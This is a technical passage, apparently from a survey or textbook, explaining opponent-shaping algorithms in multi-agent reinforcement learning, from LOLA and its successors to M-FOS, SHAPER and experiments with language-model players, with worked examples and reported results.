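LOLA is best known for learning tit-for-tat without being instructed to, and a small calculation shows how it can. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, each player receives −2 per round, gains 2 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player −1, and mutual defection −2. Suppose the follower cooperates with probability y in every round, and the leader cooperates with probability a after the follower has cooperated and b after it has defected. The slope of the follower's average payoff in y is then 2(a − b) − 1, so the follower learns to cooperate only if a exceeds b by more than one half.

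Suppose a, b and y all start at one half. Cooperating reduces the leader's payoff by 1, so its naive gradient is −0.5 for both a and b, and a naive leader lowers both. The influence term is +4η for a and −4η for b, because increasing a − b pushes the follower towards cooperation, which adds 2 to the leader's payoff. With η = 0.25, the totals are +0.5 for a and −1.5 for b, so the leader becomes more likely to reward cooperation and much less likely to forgive defection. Once a − b exceeds one half, the follower's own gradient favours cooperation. A leader without memory would have to keep a equal to b, and the two influence terms would cancel.

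### Estimating the update from play

In small games a program can compute these derivatives exactly. For larger ones, Foerster and colleagues estimate the mixed second derivative F_yx from records of play, as the average of

Σ_t γ^t r_F,t · ( Σ_{l≤t} ∇_x log π_L(a_l | s_l) ) ( Σ_{l≤t} ∇_y log π_F(b_l | s_l) )ᵀ.

Here r_F,t is the follower's reward at step t, and a_l and b_l are the leader's and follower's actions at step l. The estimate credits each reward to all the earlier actions of both agents, since any of them may have contributed to it. The product of the two sums is a matrix with one entry for each pair of leader and follower parameters. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and the experiments used batches of 4,000 games.

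The formula requires the follower's parameters. A leader without access to them can estimate them by finding the parameters that make the follower's recorded actions most probable. It uses these estimates in the formula and refits them as the follower learns. The leader still needs the follower's rewards r_F, so this version of LOLA suits a follower whose policy is hidden but whose goal is known.

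### The original experiments

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, two naive learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, close to what permanent defection would give, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the naive learners. When LOLA estimated its gradients from play, its average reward fell to −1.17 and the probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66 per cent.

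In those runs, both players used the same learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also paired different rules, including a "second-order" LOLA, which assumes the other player is a LOLA learner. Each cell below gives the average payoff per round for the learner named in that row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
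| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

The real leader-follower test is LOLA paired with a naive learner. The leader, LOLA, earned 0.71 more per round than a naive learner would have in its place, and the follower gained 0.45. LOLA was also the best reported rule against every opponent in the table, which suggests that neither player would gain by abandoning it. But Foerster and colleagues did not test opponents that deliberately search for ways to exploit a LOLA learner, and they expected that such ways might exist. In a tournament with four older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

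Matching pennies tests whether learning is stable. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play at even odds. If x and y measure how far the players are from even odds, their payoffs in a single round are xy and −xy. Following the naive gradients, y and −x, moves the players around the equilibrium in widening circles. LOLA's gradients are y − ηx and −x − ηy, and the extra terms pull both players back towards zero. The influence term does not vanish in this zero-sum game because the follower has taken only one step. In the iterated game, LOLA learners played the equilibrium strategy with 99 per cent probability, and naive learners never did. However, LOLA only reached the middle of the tournament table in this game.

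The Coin Game is harder because cooperation takes a sequence of moves. A red agent and a blue agent move about a grid, collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but the red agent loses 2 when the blue agent takes a red coin, and vice versa. If both agents take coins of either colour, they average zero points. The policies were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour. When the LOLA learners had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour, that share was about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected if they ignored colour. Many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so a leader that sees only behaviour cannot recover the true ones.

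### Two leaders and no follower

LOLA's formula treats the other agent as a naive follower, so when two LOLA learners play each other, each has the wrong model of the other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a tandem whose riders face in opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. The first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y. Both want the forces to roughly cancel, but each wants to be the one pedalling forwards.

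Naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1, where their losses add up to zero. These points are *stable fixed points*, meaning that each player's own gradient is zero and small disturbances do not grow. A LOLA rider at such a point pedals harder because it expects a naive partner to respond by easing off. When the partner also uses LOLA, it pedals harder for the same reason, and the two settle at x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), where α is the learning rate that both use and assume. For α = 0.1, x + y is 4/3 and the riders' average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

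Their fix, stable opponent shaping (SOS), builds on an older rule, *LookAhead*. LookAhead omits the influence term but keeps the correction that the original LOLA dropped, so it anticipates the other player's step without trying to change it. It preserves stable fixed points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. SOS adds the influence term back with a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls when the influence term opposes the LookAhead step too strongly, and it approaches zero as the players' own gradients do. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close to one and the learning rate is small enough. Its average loss over 300 runs of the tandem game fell to zero, and it did as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

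SOS can match LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual tit-for-tat is already an equilibrium there, but a leader's best commitment often isn't an equilibrium. In the quadratic example, the players' own gradients are both zero only at x = y = 0, so SOS can settle only there, where the leader earns nothing. LOLA earns 0.36 because it moves away from that fixed point. SOS therefore corrects LOLA for two learners of equal standing, but a leader whose follower really is naive would do worse by adopting it.

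Many suspected that LOLA's false assumption about the other player caused its arrogance. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *COLA* by constructing learners whose assumptions about each other are true. One way is to go from LOLA to second-order LOLA and beyond until the predictions stop changing, but they may never stop. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, for example, the predicted steps roughly double at each level. COLA (consistent LOLA) instead trains two neural networks, one for each player. Each network takes both players' parameters as input and outputs its player's update. Training reduces the mismatch between each output and the gradient step that player would take if it correctly anticipated the other network's output.

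In the tandem game, COLA reduced this mismatch to almost zero, but the players still did not reach the stable fixed points. Willi and colleagues also proved that mutually consistent updates need not preserve any stable fixed points. Correct beliefs about the other learner are therefore not enough to prevent arrogance, which Willi and colleagues describe as an open problem for opponent shaping as a whole.

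Consistency did help at high look-ahead rates. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. SOS and LOLA with the first-order approximation crashed, while COLA and LOLA without the approximation swerved. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the equal split. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat at a look-ahead rate of 1 and reached nearly the best total payoff. At a rate of 0.03, every method, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection. COLA needs the payoffs, parameters and gradients of both players, and Willi and colleagues left extending it to large neural-network policies for later work.

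### One behaviour, many parameterisations

Even with a naive follower, LOLA's result depends on how the follower's policy is written down. Suppose the follower in the quadratic example stores a number z and plays y = 2z. It can behave exactly as before, but a gradient step of size 0.1 in z moves y four times as far. The leader's gradient becomes −2x + 1.6, so it settles at x = 0.8 and earns 0.96 instead of 0.36. This follower really does learn faster, so a leader that knows about z is right to treat it differently. A leader that sees only behaviour cannot tell the two followers apart. (The Stackelberg gradient leads to x = 1 in both cases.)

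Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the way a policy is parameterized can determine whether LOLA learns to cooperate. When each policy was a table of five probabilities, well-tuned LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. After a change of coordinates that left every policy available, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. With neural network policies, LOLA failed when the gains from cooperation were small.

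Their method, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change. The leader looks for the new policy x′ that maximises

L(x′, y′) − β_out D(x, x′),

where D is a measure of how far apart the action probabilities of two policies are. The follower's response y′ maximises F(x′, y′) − β_in D(y, y′). If both problems have a unique solution, policies that behave alike produce updates that behave alike. The penalty β_in does the work of the step size in LOLA. At β_in = 0 the follower's response is a full best response, and the leader is a Stackelberg leader that moves cautiously.

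The exact solution usually can't be computed, so Zhao and colleagues approximate each maximisation by gradient steps and differentiate through the follower's steps. This version learned tit-for-tat with neural networks and kept most of its success under the change of coordinates. In a harder test, with recurrent networks that could remember the whole game, POLA learners nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects. LOLA learners often ended in mutual defection.

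POLA also works better when the other learner's policy is hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners that had to infer each other's policies from behaviour did about as well as those that could read the parameters, and in the Coin Game they cooperated only slightly less. But each update requires many simulated games, and in these experiments the leader could simulate them because it knew the environment's rules.

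### Followers that act on their action values

A leader can avoid differentiating through learning steps by assuming how the follower acts. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the follower's policy π_F has the same form as the entropy-regularised follower's policy in Stackelberg learning, with λ = 1. The follower therefore favours actions with a high *action value* Q_F, the return it expects after taking them. The leader can influence Q_F because the follower's return depends on what the leader does next. If the leader retaliates after a defection, defecting becomes less valuable and the follower should defect less often.

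The leader's gradient is

E[ Σ_t A_L,t ( ∇log π_L(a_t | s_t) + ∇log π_F(b_t | s_t) ) ].

A_L,t is the leader's *advantage* at step t: how much better the two agents' actions at that step are for the leader than it expects on average in that state. The part with π_L is the ordinary policy gradient. The part with π_F is zero for a naive learner. It contains the first derivative of the follower's return with respect to the leader's policy, which the leader can estimate from games it has already played. When a follower's action was good for the leader, the update changes the leader's later behaviour so that the action brings the follower a higher return. To calculate the update, the leader needs the follower's rewards and an estimate of the follower's action values, but no model of the follower's learning rule.

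In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, LOQA agents playing each other averaged a reward of 0.3 per step, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that takes every coin, they averaged −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA. Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because it takes more moves. All three LOQA runs passed a demanding test of cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to six by six, and two of the three passed at seven by seven. On grids larger than three by three, the test was not passed by any run of POLA or of M-FOS, a method that shapes over a whole course of learning. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the pass mark with LOQA's higher returns in mind and ran the other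 two methods with their published settings at every grid size.

The LOQA agents trained against current and past copies of themselves, so the follower was usually another LOQA agent. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a finite set of actions and cannot shape a follower that does not choose actions based on its action values.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the update further and extended it to continuous actions. In LOQA, the gradient of the follower's action value is a sum over the leader's later actions, in which each action's weight depends on how much it helps the follower. Grouping the terms by leader action leaves an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage. For two players it is

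A*_L,t = A_L,t + βγ ( Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_L,k ) A_F,t,

where A_F,t is the follower's advantage at step t and β sets the strength of the shaping. With several followers, the leader adds one such term for each.

The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for the leader. If they have gone well, the leader becomes more likely to do what benefits the follower, and if they have gone badly, less likely. Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and cooperating now would cost the leader 0.5 and benefit the follower by 1. If the only earlier round went 2 better than expected for the leader, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.12. If that round went 2 worse, it is −2.12. The leader therefore learns to reciprocate good and bad treatment, much like a tit-for-tat player.

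Duque and colleagues proved that earlier opponent-shaping methods implicitly align advantages in this way, and they report strong cooperation and resistance to exploitation in a range of social dilemmas. Because the method needs little computation, researchers have since applied it to much larger policies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that naive multi-agent training made language models play greedily in every social dilemma tested, and used Advantage Alignment to train models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

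*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies opponent shaping to climate investment, using a simulation called InvestESG. By default, the simulation has five companies and three investors and covers 100 years. Companies decide what share of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. The spending lowers the risk of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought for everyone, but each company bears the cost of its own.

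With the simulation's original settings, selfish learners did about as well as the group could, so there was no dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about environmental scores did not change the outcome. Duque and colleagues therefore made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective, and selfish learning then fell short of what the group could achieve. In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than a standard policy-gradient method, with or without environmental incentives for the investors. It reached the same final climate risk with much less spending.

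This is good evidence that the method works with several agents and continuous choices. It is a much weaker guide to climate policy, because the dilemma appeared only after the 70-fold change. The designers also trained the simulated companies and investors and could see all their rewards, whereas a real investor would face companies that choose how they learn and may hide what they want.

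## Opponent shaping over a whole course of learning

A leader that plans over the follower's whole course of learning may gain by building up the follower's cooperation over many episodes and exploiting it later. LOLA doesn't take this gain into account, because it anticipates only the follower's next learning step. In the prisoner's dilemma of the LOLA experiments, each player gets −2 in a round if neither cooperates, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose the follower cooperates with probability y in every round and takes a gradient step of size 0.1 after each episode, which is a long series of rounds. Its gradient is +1 if the leader plays tit-for-tat and −1 if the leader always defects, so y rises or falls by 0.1 per episode.

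When y is 0.9, the leader plays tit-for-tat for an episode, earning −1.1 per round, and y rises to 1. It then defects throughout the next episode, earning 0 per round, and y falls back to 0.9. Over repeated cycles, the leader averages −0.55 per round, compared with −1 under mutual cooperation. The follower averages −2.05, slightly less than the −2 it could secure by always defecting.

### The meta-game

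A leader can learn strategies of this kind without any formula for the follower's learning. The method M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treats the follower's whole course of learning as a game of its own, the *meta-game*. Each step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the underlying game. Training proceeds as follows:

1. A trial starts with a new, untrained follower. The state of the meta-game consists of the policies of all the players.
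2. The leader's network takes in this state and outputs the policy that the leader will use in the next episode.
3. The players play the episode. The leader's return from it is the reward for that step of the meta-game.
4. The follower updates its policy by its own learning rule, which produces the next state.
5. After a fixed number of episodes (100 in the matrix games), the trial ends. The leader's network then changes so as to increase the total reward over the trial, and the next trial begins.

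In the meta-game, the follower's learning rule is part of what determines the next state, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the leader without access to the follower's gradients, learning rule or rewards. But each sample of the meta-game is an entire course of learning. The leader needs a great many samples, and it can usually get only one from another party's learner.

M-FOS also isn't fully black-box in the matrix games, where the leader observes the follower's policy, a list of five probabilities, after every episode. In the Coin Game, where the follower is a neural network, the leader observes only recordings of past play.

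### Extortion and reciprocity

Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with several kinds of learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Other player | M-FOS earns | Other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned only −1.30 against the same naive learner, although it had an exact model of the learner's next step. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between a harsher policy and defection, much like the cycle above. The naive learner's −2.14 is below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself, so M-FOS was exploiting how slowly the learner learned.

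A leader has less room to exploit a follower that adapts at once, but it can still take most of the gains from cooperation. Suppose the leader cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the follower has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the follower cooperates a fraction y of the time, its payoff is −2 + 0.2y and the leader's is −2 + 1.4y. The follower still does better by cooperating, but the leader gains seven times as much from it. Policies like this are *extortion* strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a follower that saw the leader's next policy and played its best response, M-FOS learned approximate extortion and earned −0.71.

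For each pairing, the table reports the better result from two training methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and a genetic algorithm, which tries many randomly altered networks and keeps the best. PPO produced the −0.51 against the naive learner, compared with about −0.75 for the genetic algorithm. Only the genetic algorithm learned to exploit LOLA. The PPO leader cooperated with LOLA instead, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

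In all these pairings, M-FOS maximised its own return, so whether it extorted or cooperated depended on the partner. Another M-FOS leader can retaliate, which a naive learner does not do deliberately. But when two M-FOS leaders train together from the start, each learns against a partner that keeps changing, and the outcome depends heavily on their initial policies. Lu and colleagues therefore started with only naive partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS leaders. The resulting policies were close to tit-for-tat.

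In the game of Chicken, M-FOS, the leader, did worse than LOLA when it started from a random policy. After a single update, LOLA drove straight ahead with high probability, so M-FOS had to swerve. M-FOS earned −0.94 and LOLA earned 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5, because M-FOS committed first.

In the Coin Game, two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS leaders scored 20.56 each. When M-FOS played a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62. Over the course of a trial, the PPO learner gradually picked up more coins of its own colour, which suggests that M-FOS had changed what its opponent learned. However, some of M-FOS's lead may reflect greater skill at the game, since it had played many more trials than its untrained follower.

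### A leader that stays the same throughout the trial

The M-FOS leader changes its policy as the follower learns. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) instead trains leaders that keep one policy for the whole trial. A new follower takes 50 gradient steps against this policy, and the leader's score is its total return over those steps. This is close to a Stackelberg commitment, except that the leader also benefits if the follower learns the desired response quickly.

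Balaguer and colleagues trained the leader in two ways. One version differentiates through all 50 of the follower's updates, which requires white-box access. The other uses *evolution strategies*. It makes 256 randomly altered copies of the leader, lets a follower learn against each, and moves the leader's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. Across twelve matrix games, both versions did clearly better than the best alternative, often a hand-written rule, in the prisoner's dilemma and matched it in the other eleven.

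A leader without gradients may need many restarts. The second version made 10,000 updates with 256 followers each, or 2.56 million courses of learning. This is practical when a follower is a list of five probabilities, but if each follower took a day to train, the same procedure would take about 7,000 years of computing.

In their other experiment, the leader's objective was instead the total welfare of its followers. Four players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the leader decides how to divide it. If the leader splits it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 for each unit contributed, so selfish players contribute nothing. Balaguer and colleagues trained a leader by differentiating through simulated players' learning, and this leader produced more welfare than four simple rules, including an equal split and shares proportional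 to contributions.

They then tested the trained leader with 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds for real money. It again did better than the simple rules. This is unusual evidence of a leader influencing followers with goals of their own, though the goal was known because bonuses depended on each player's return. The evidence is also weaker than the number of groups suggests, because the program played random moves for anyone who dropped out. Balaguer and colleagues removed these moves, 39 per cent of the total, from the analysis, but many of the remaining people must have played partly with random partners.

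### History and context

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, ask what a leader must remember to shape a follower. They distinguish *history*, what has happened so far in the current episode, from *context*, what happened in earlier episodes of the trial. Tit-for-tat needs history because it responds to the last move. A leader needs context to notice that a follower is learning more slowly or has stopped learning.

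M-FOS uses two networks, one for each kind of memory, and the leader in *The Good Shepherd* remembers at most the previous round. Khan and colleagues' method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the trial ends. They trained it with evolution strategies.

Matching pennies shows why a leader needs memory. A follower can learn the best response to any fixed, memoryless policy, so a leader with such a policy can do no better than choose heads and tails with equal probability and earn 0 on average. In Khan and colleagues' tests against naive learners, the *Good Shepherd* leader earned 0.0 per round, M-FOS 0.8 and SHAPER 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, *Good Shepherd* earned −1.0, M-FOS −0.6 and SHAPER −0.1. SHAPER's follower earned −2.8, close to the worst possible payoff.

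To isolate the value of context, Khan and colleagues used a follower that stopped learning after two episodes. The leader should then stop teaching and best-respond to the follower's frozen policy. SHAPER did so and earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was wiped between episodes. In another test, however, the version without context did just as well when episodes were long, because a long episode reveals enough about the follower's current policy.

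The Coin Game turned out to be a poor test of shaping. Although the *Good Shepherd* leader had no memory of past moves, it did about as well there as SHAPER. Khan and colleagues found that the current position often reveals what the players have just done. For example, two agents standing on the same square as a coin have almost certainly just gone for that coin. Trained leaders could also take every coin before an untrained follower reached it, which kept the follower from learning anything.

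They therefore turned to a larger game, *IPD in the Matrix*. The players walk around a grid, of which they see only part, and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. The table shows average rewards per episode over 100 runs.

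| Leader | Leader earns | Naive follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| *Good Shepherd* | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| None (two naive learners) | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here the follower also gained a great deal from having a leader, whereas in the simple prisoner's dilemma SHAPER left it worse off than mutual defection would have. Early in the trial, SHAPER collected nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left the follower with mostly cooperate coins, and because it earned rewards while holding them, it learned to collect more. SHAPER therefore influenced the follower partly by changing which coins were available to it.

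### How the cost grows

The leader may have to explore an enormous number of states, because every combination of policies is a separate state of the meta-game. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) calculated how many episodes are enough for a simplified M-FOS leader that rounds every policy to a point on a grid. The leader treats any combination it has not tried often enough as though it gave the maximum reward, so it keeps exploring until it has tried them all often enough.

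The proof assumes that the followers are naive and learn by updating a table of action values. The underlying game must have finitely many states and actions, episodes and trials must have fixed lengths, and rewards must be bounded. The leader's reward and the followers' updates must also change smoothly with the policies. With high probability, the leader then plays within ε of the best possible return, plus a rounding error, in all but about

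N² M / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

episodes, where N is the number of states in the meta-game and M is the number of policies the leader can choose from.

M and N both grow exponentially with the size of the underlying game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a table covers five states and two actions, so it has ten entries. If each entry can take ten values after rounding, M is 10¹⁰ and N, which covers both players' tables, is 10²⁰. The bound is proportional to 10⁵⁰. If the leader sees records of play instead of policies, N grows exponentially with the length of the record. In matching pennies, each additional round in the record multiplies the bound by 16.

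Fung and colleagues tested the last prediction in one-shot matching pennies, with records of two to four rounds and a leader that chose only between heads and tails. They report that training time grew roughly as predicted. The version that reads policies needed too much memory to run even in this game.

The result is an upper bound on the number of episodes for one exhaustive algorithm, so a leader may need fewer. M-FOS and SHAPER succeed in games where the tabular method would never finish because a neural network can treat similar policies alike.

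### Giving each action credit for what the follower learns

Followers usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel, which creates a problem for policy gradients. One action by the leader has only a small effect on the follower's next update, but that update affects every game in the batch. Suppose the batch contains 100 games. In one of them, the leader cooperates, which lowers its return by 1, and the follower's resulting update adds 0.02 to the leader's later return in each of the 100 games. Cooperating therefore changes the leader's total return by −1 + 100 × 0.02 = 1. If the policy gradient includes only the return from the game where the leader acted, the change is −1 + 0.02 = −0.98, and the leader learns not to cooperate.

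Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a gradient with the correct credit. For a batch of B games it is

E[ Σ_b Σ_t ∇log π_L(a_t^b | h_t^b) · (1/B) ( R_now^b + Σ_c R_later^c ) ],

where b and c run over the games in the batch and h_t^b is everything the leader has seen in game b during the trial. R_now^b is the leader's remaining reward in game b's current episode, and R_later^c is its reward in game c over all later episodes. The estimate is correct on average and requires no second derivatives. It also doesn't require the follower's parameters, though the leader still has to train over many trials with new followers.

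Meulemans and colleagues used exact calculations in the prisoner's dilemma to study when shaping leads to cooperation. Leaders trained against naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these leaders then trained against each other, they moved to cooperation, because each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more. Leaders that trained only with other leaders from the start stayed in mutual defection. They never saw a partner learn within a trial, so they had no evidence that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour. A mixed group of leaders and naive learners reached robust cooperation.

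The same reasoning explains why two LOLA learners cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but both do badly when they look many steps ahead. LOLA models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this naive learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself learning to extort. After many steps, it behaves like any other naive learner, so LOLA simply learns to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by testing a LOLA policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps against a new naive learner, which the policy extorted.

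With recurrent networks and sampled games, their leaders again extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. When trained with M-FOS's update rule, the same networks all ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem in the matrix games by computing returns exactly instead of sampling them.

The method also worked in a small version of *CleanUp*, in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for a while. Leaders taught naive followers to do more of the cleaning and to zap less, but the followers still earned more than they did with leaders trained by the other methods. When leaders played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

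### Followers that adapt in context

Restarting takes much less computation when the follower adapts within an episode, like the one Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such followers for the prisoner's dilemma. Each follower was a sequence model, a network that reads the record of the episode so far, and it trained against random fixed policies. Without advance information about which policy it would face, it learned to identify the policy from the first moves and then best-respond within the episode's 100 rounds.

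Weis and colleagues then froze this follower and trained a new leader against it. The leader learned to extort the follower by making cooperation its best response while keeping the larger share of the payoff. When two such leaders trained against each other, they came to cooperate, as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. Here the follower adapted fully within a single episode, so each new episode gave the leader an unadapted follower.

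The separate stages were unnecessary. Weis and colleagues trained sequence models from the start in a mixed pool, with half of their episodes against another learning model and half against random fixed policies. These models learned to cooperate with each other under two different reinforcement-learning methods, one of them standard. They learned to defect if they were told who their partner was or never met the fixed policies. In both cases they did not need to infer the partner's behaviour from its moves, so they did not become the adaptable followers that make extortion, and then cooperation, worth learning.

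### Language models as leader and follower

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts these methods to language models. In its method, ShapeLLM, both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. Each answers a prompt with a single token that stands for a move, such as "C" or "D". A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The follower updates by PPO after every episode and the leader after every trial.

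The follower's prompt contains the rules and the last round's moves. The leader's prompt also contains a running count of how often each outcome has occurred during the trial. This count supplies the context that SHAPER keeps in its recurrent memory. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average payoffs per round across five training runs with a leader and five or ten without one.

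| Game | Two naive learners | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The leader earned 3.96, so it nearly always defected while the follower nearly always cooperated. A follower that best-responds would earn at least 1, since it can always defect, and that would leave the leader with at most 3.67. The follower had therefore learned a bad policy and was stuck in it. This is probably because PPO learns only from moves the follower tries, and a follower that almost never defects rarely gets data on what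 defection would earn. During training, the leader cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady, then slowly reduced it to almost nothing.

In Chicken, two naive learners settled on one of the two outcomes where only one player swerves, and their payoffs averaged 2 across runs. The leader always got its preferred outcome by not swerving from early in training onward.

The last two games test whether shaping can help both players. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing. Of the naive pairs, 90 per cent ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a leader hunted the stag. The other game keeps the follower's payoffs from the ordinary dilemma but gives the leader 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. This change to the leader's payoff led the pair to cooperate and raised the follower's earnings from 0.10 to 2.86.

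However, choosing an objective that helps the follower is not straightforward. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the leader with the sum of both players' payoffs. In a single round, the leader's best move is then to cooperate whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is to defect.

The leader's extra information doesn't explain these results. When one of two naive learners also saw a count of outcomes within the current episode, both still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and close to zero in matching pennies. In Chicken the informed player at first seemed to benefit, with 2.60 against 1.38. But changing the follower's action labels, which altered its initial behaviour, left the informed player with 1.00 and the follower with 3.00.

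Garcia Segura and colleagues used such changes of label to create followers that initially chose the first action (cooperate, heads or swerve) about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The leader earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies, and between 2.95 and 3.00 in Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, followers earned slightly less the more cooperative they were at the start, from 0.07 for the least cooperative to 0.01 for the most.

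These scores show that a leader can be trained for each of these followers, but not that one leader can handle them all. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate leader for each follower, adjusted its training settings to the game and the follower, and evaluated it only with that follower. Every follower was also the same small model learning by PPO, and each player had only two possible moves. Because each action was a single token, the models could not negotiate, threaten or explain themselves. If they could use language, either side might use it to strengthen or resist the shaping.

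## Configurable environments: leading by changing the follower's world

SHAPER influenced its follower partly by changing which coins were left to collect, but it had to play in the same world to do so. A leader that controls the environment's settings can change the follower's world more directly, for example by putting an obstacle in a doorway or choosing a student's next exercise. The follower then learns in the changed environment.

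### When leader and follower share a goal

*Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) formally defined this idea. A configurable MDP has a set of policies available to the agent and a set of possible configurations, each with its own transition probabilities P. Solving it means finding the configuration P and policy π that together give the highest expected return J. In one of the paper's examples, a driver can also adjust the car, and the best settings and the best way to drive depend on each other.

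If the configuration has adjustable parameters ω, the gradient of the return is

∇J(ω) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_s′ ∇P(s′ | s_t, a_t; ω) · U(s_t, a_t, s′) ],

where U(s, a, s′) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and lands in s′. The update makes moves to valuable states more likely. It needs no influence term when the goal is shared, because that term is zero once the follower has best-responded, as in a zero-sum game.

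Their algorithm, Safe Policy-Model Iteration (SPMI), improves the policy and the configuration together. At each step it picks a target policy and a target configuration that look best from the current pair, and moves part of the way towards them:

π′ = α π_target + (1 − α) π,  P′ = β P_target + (1 − β) P.

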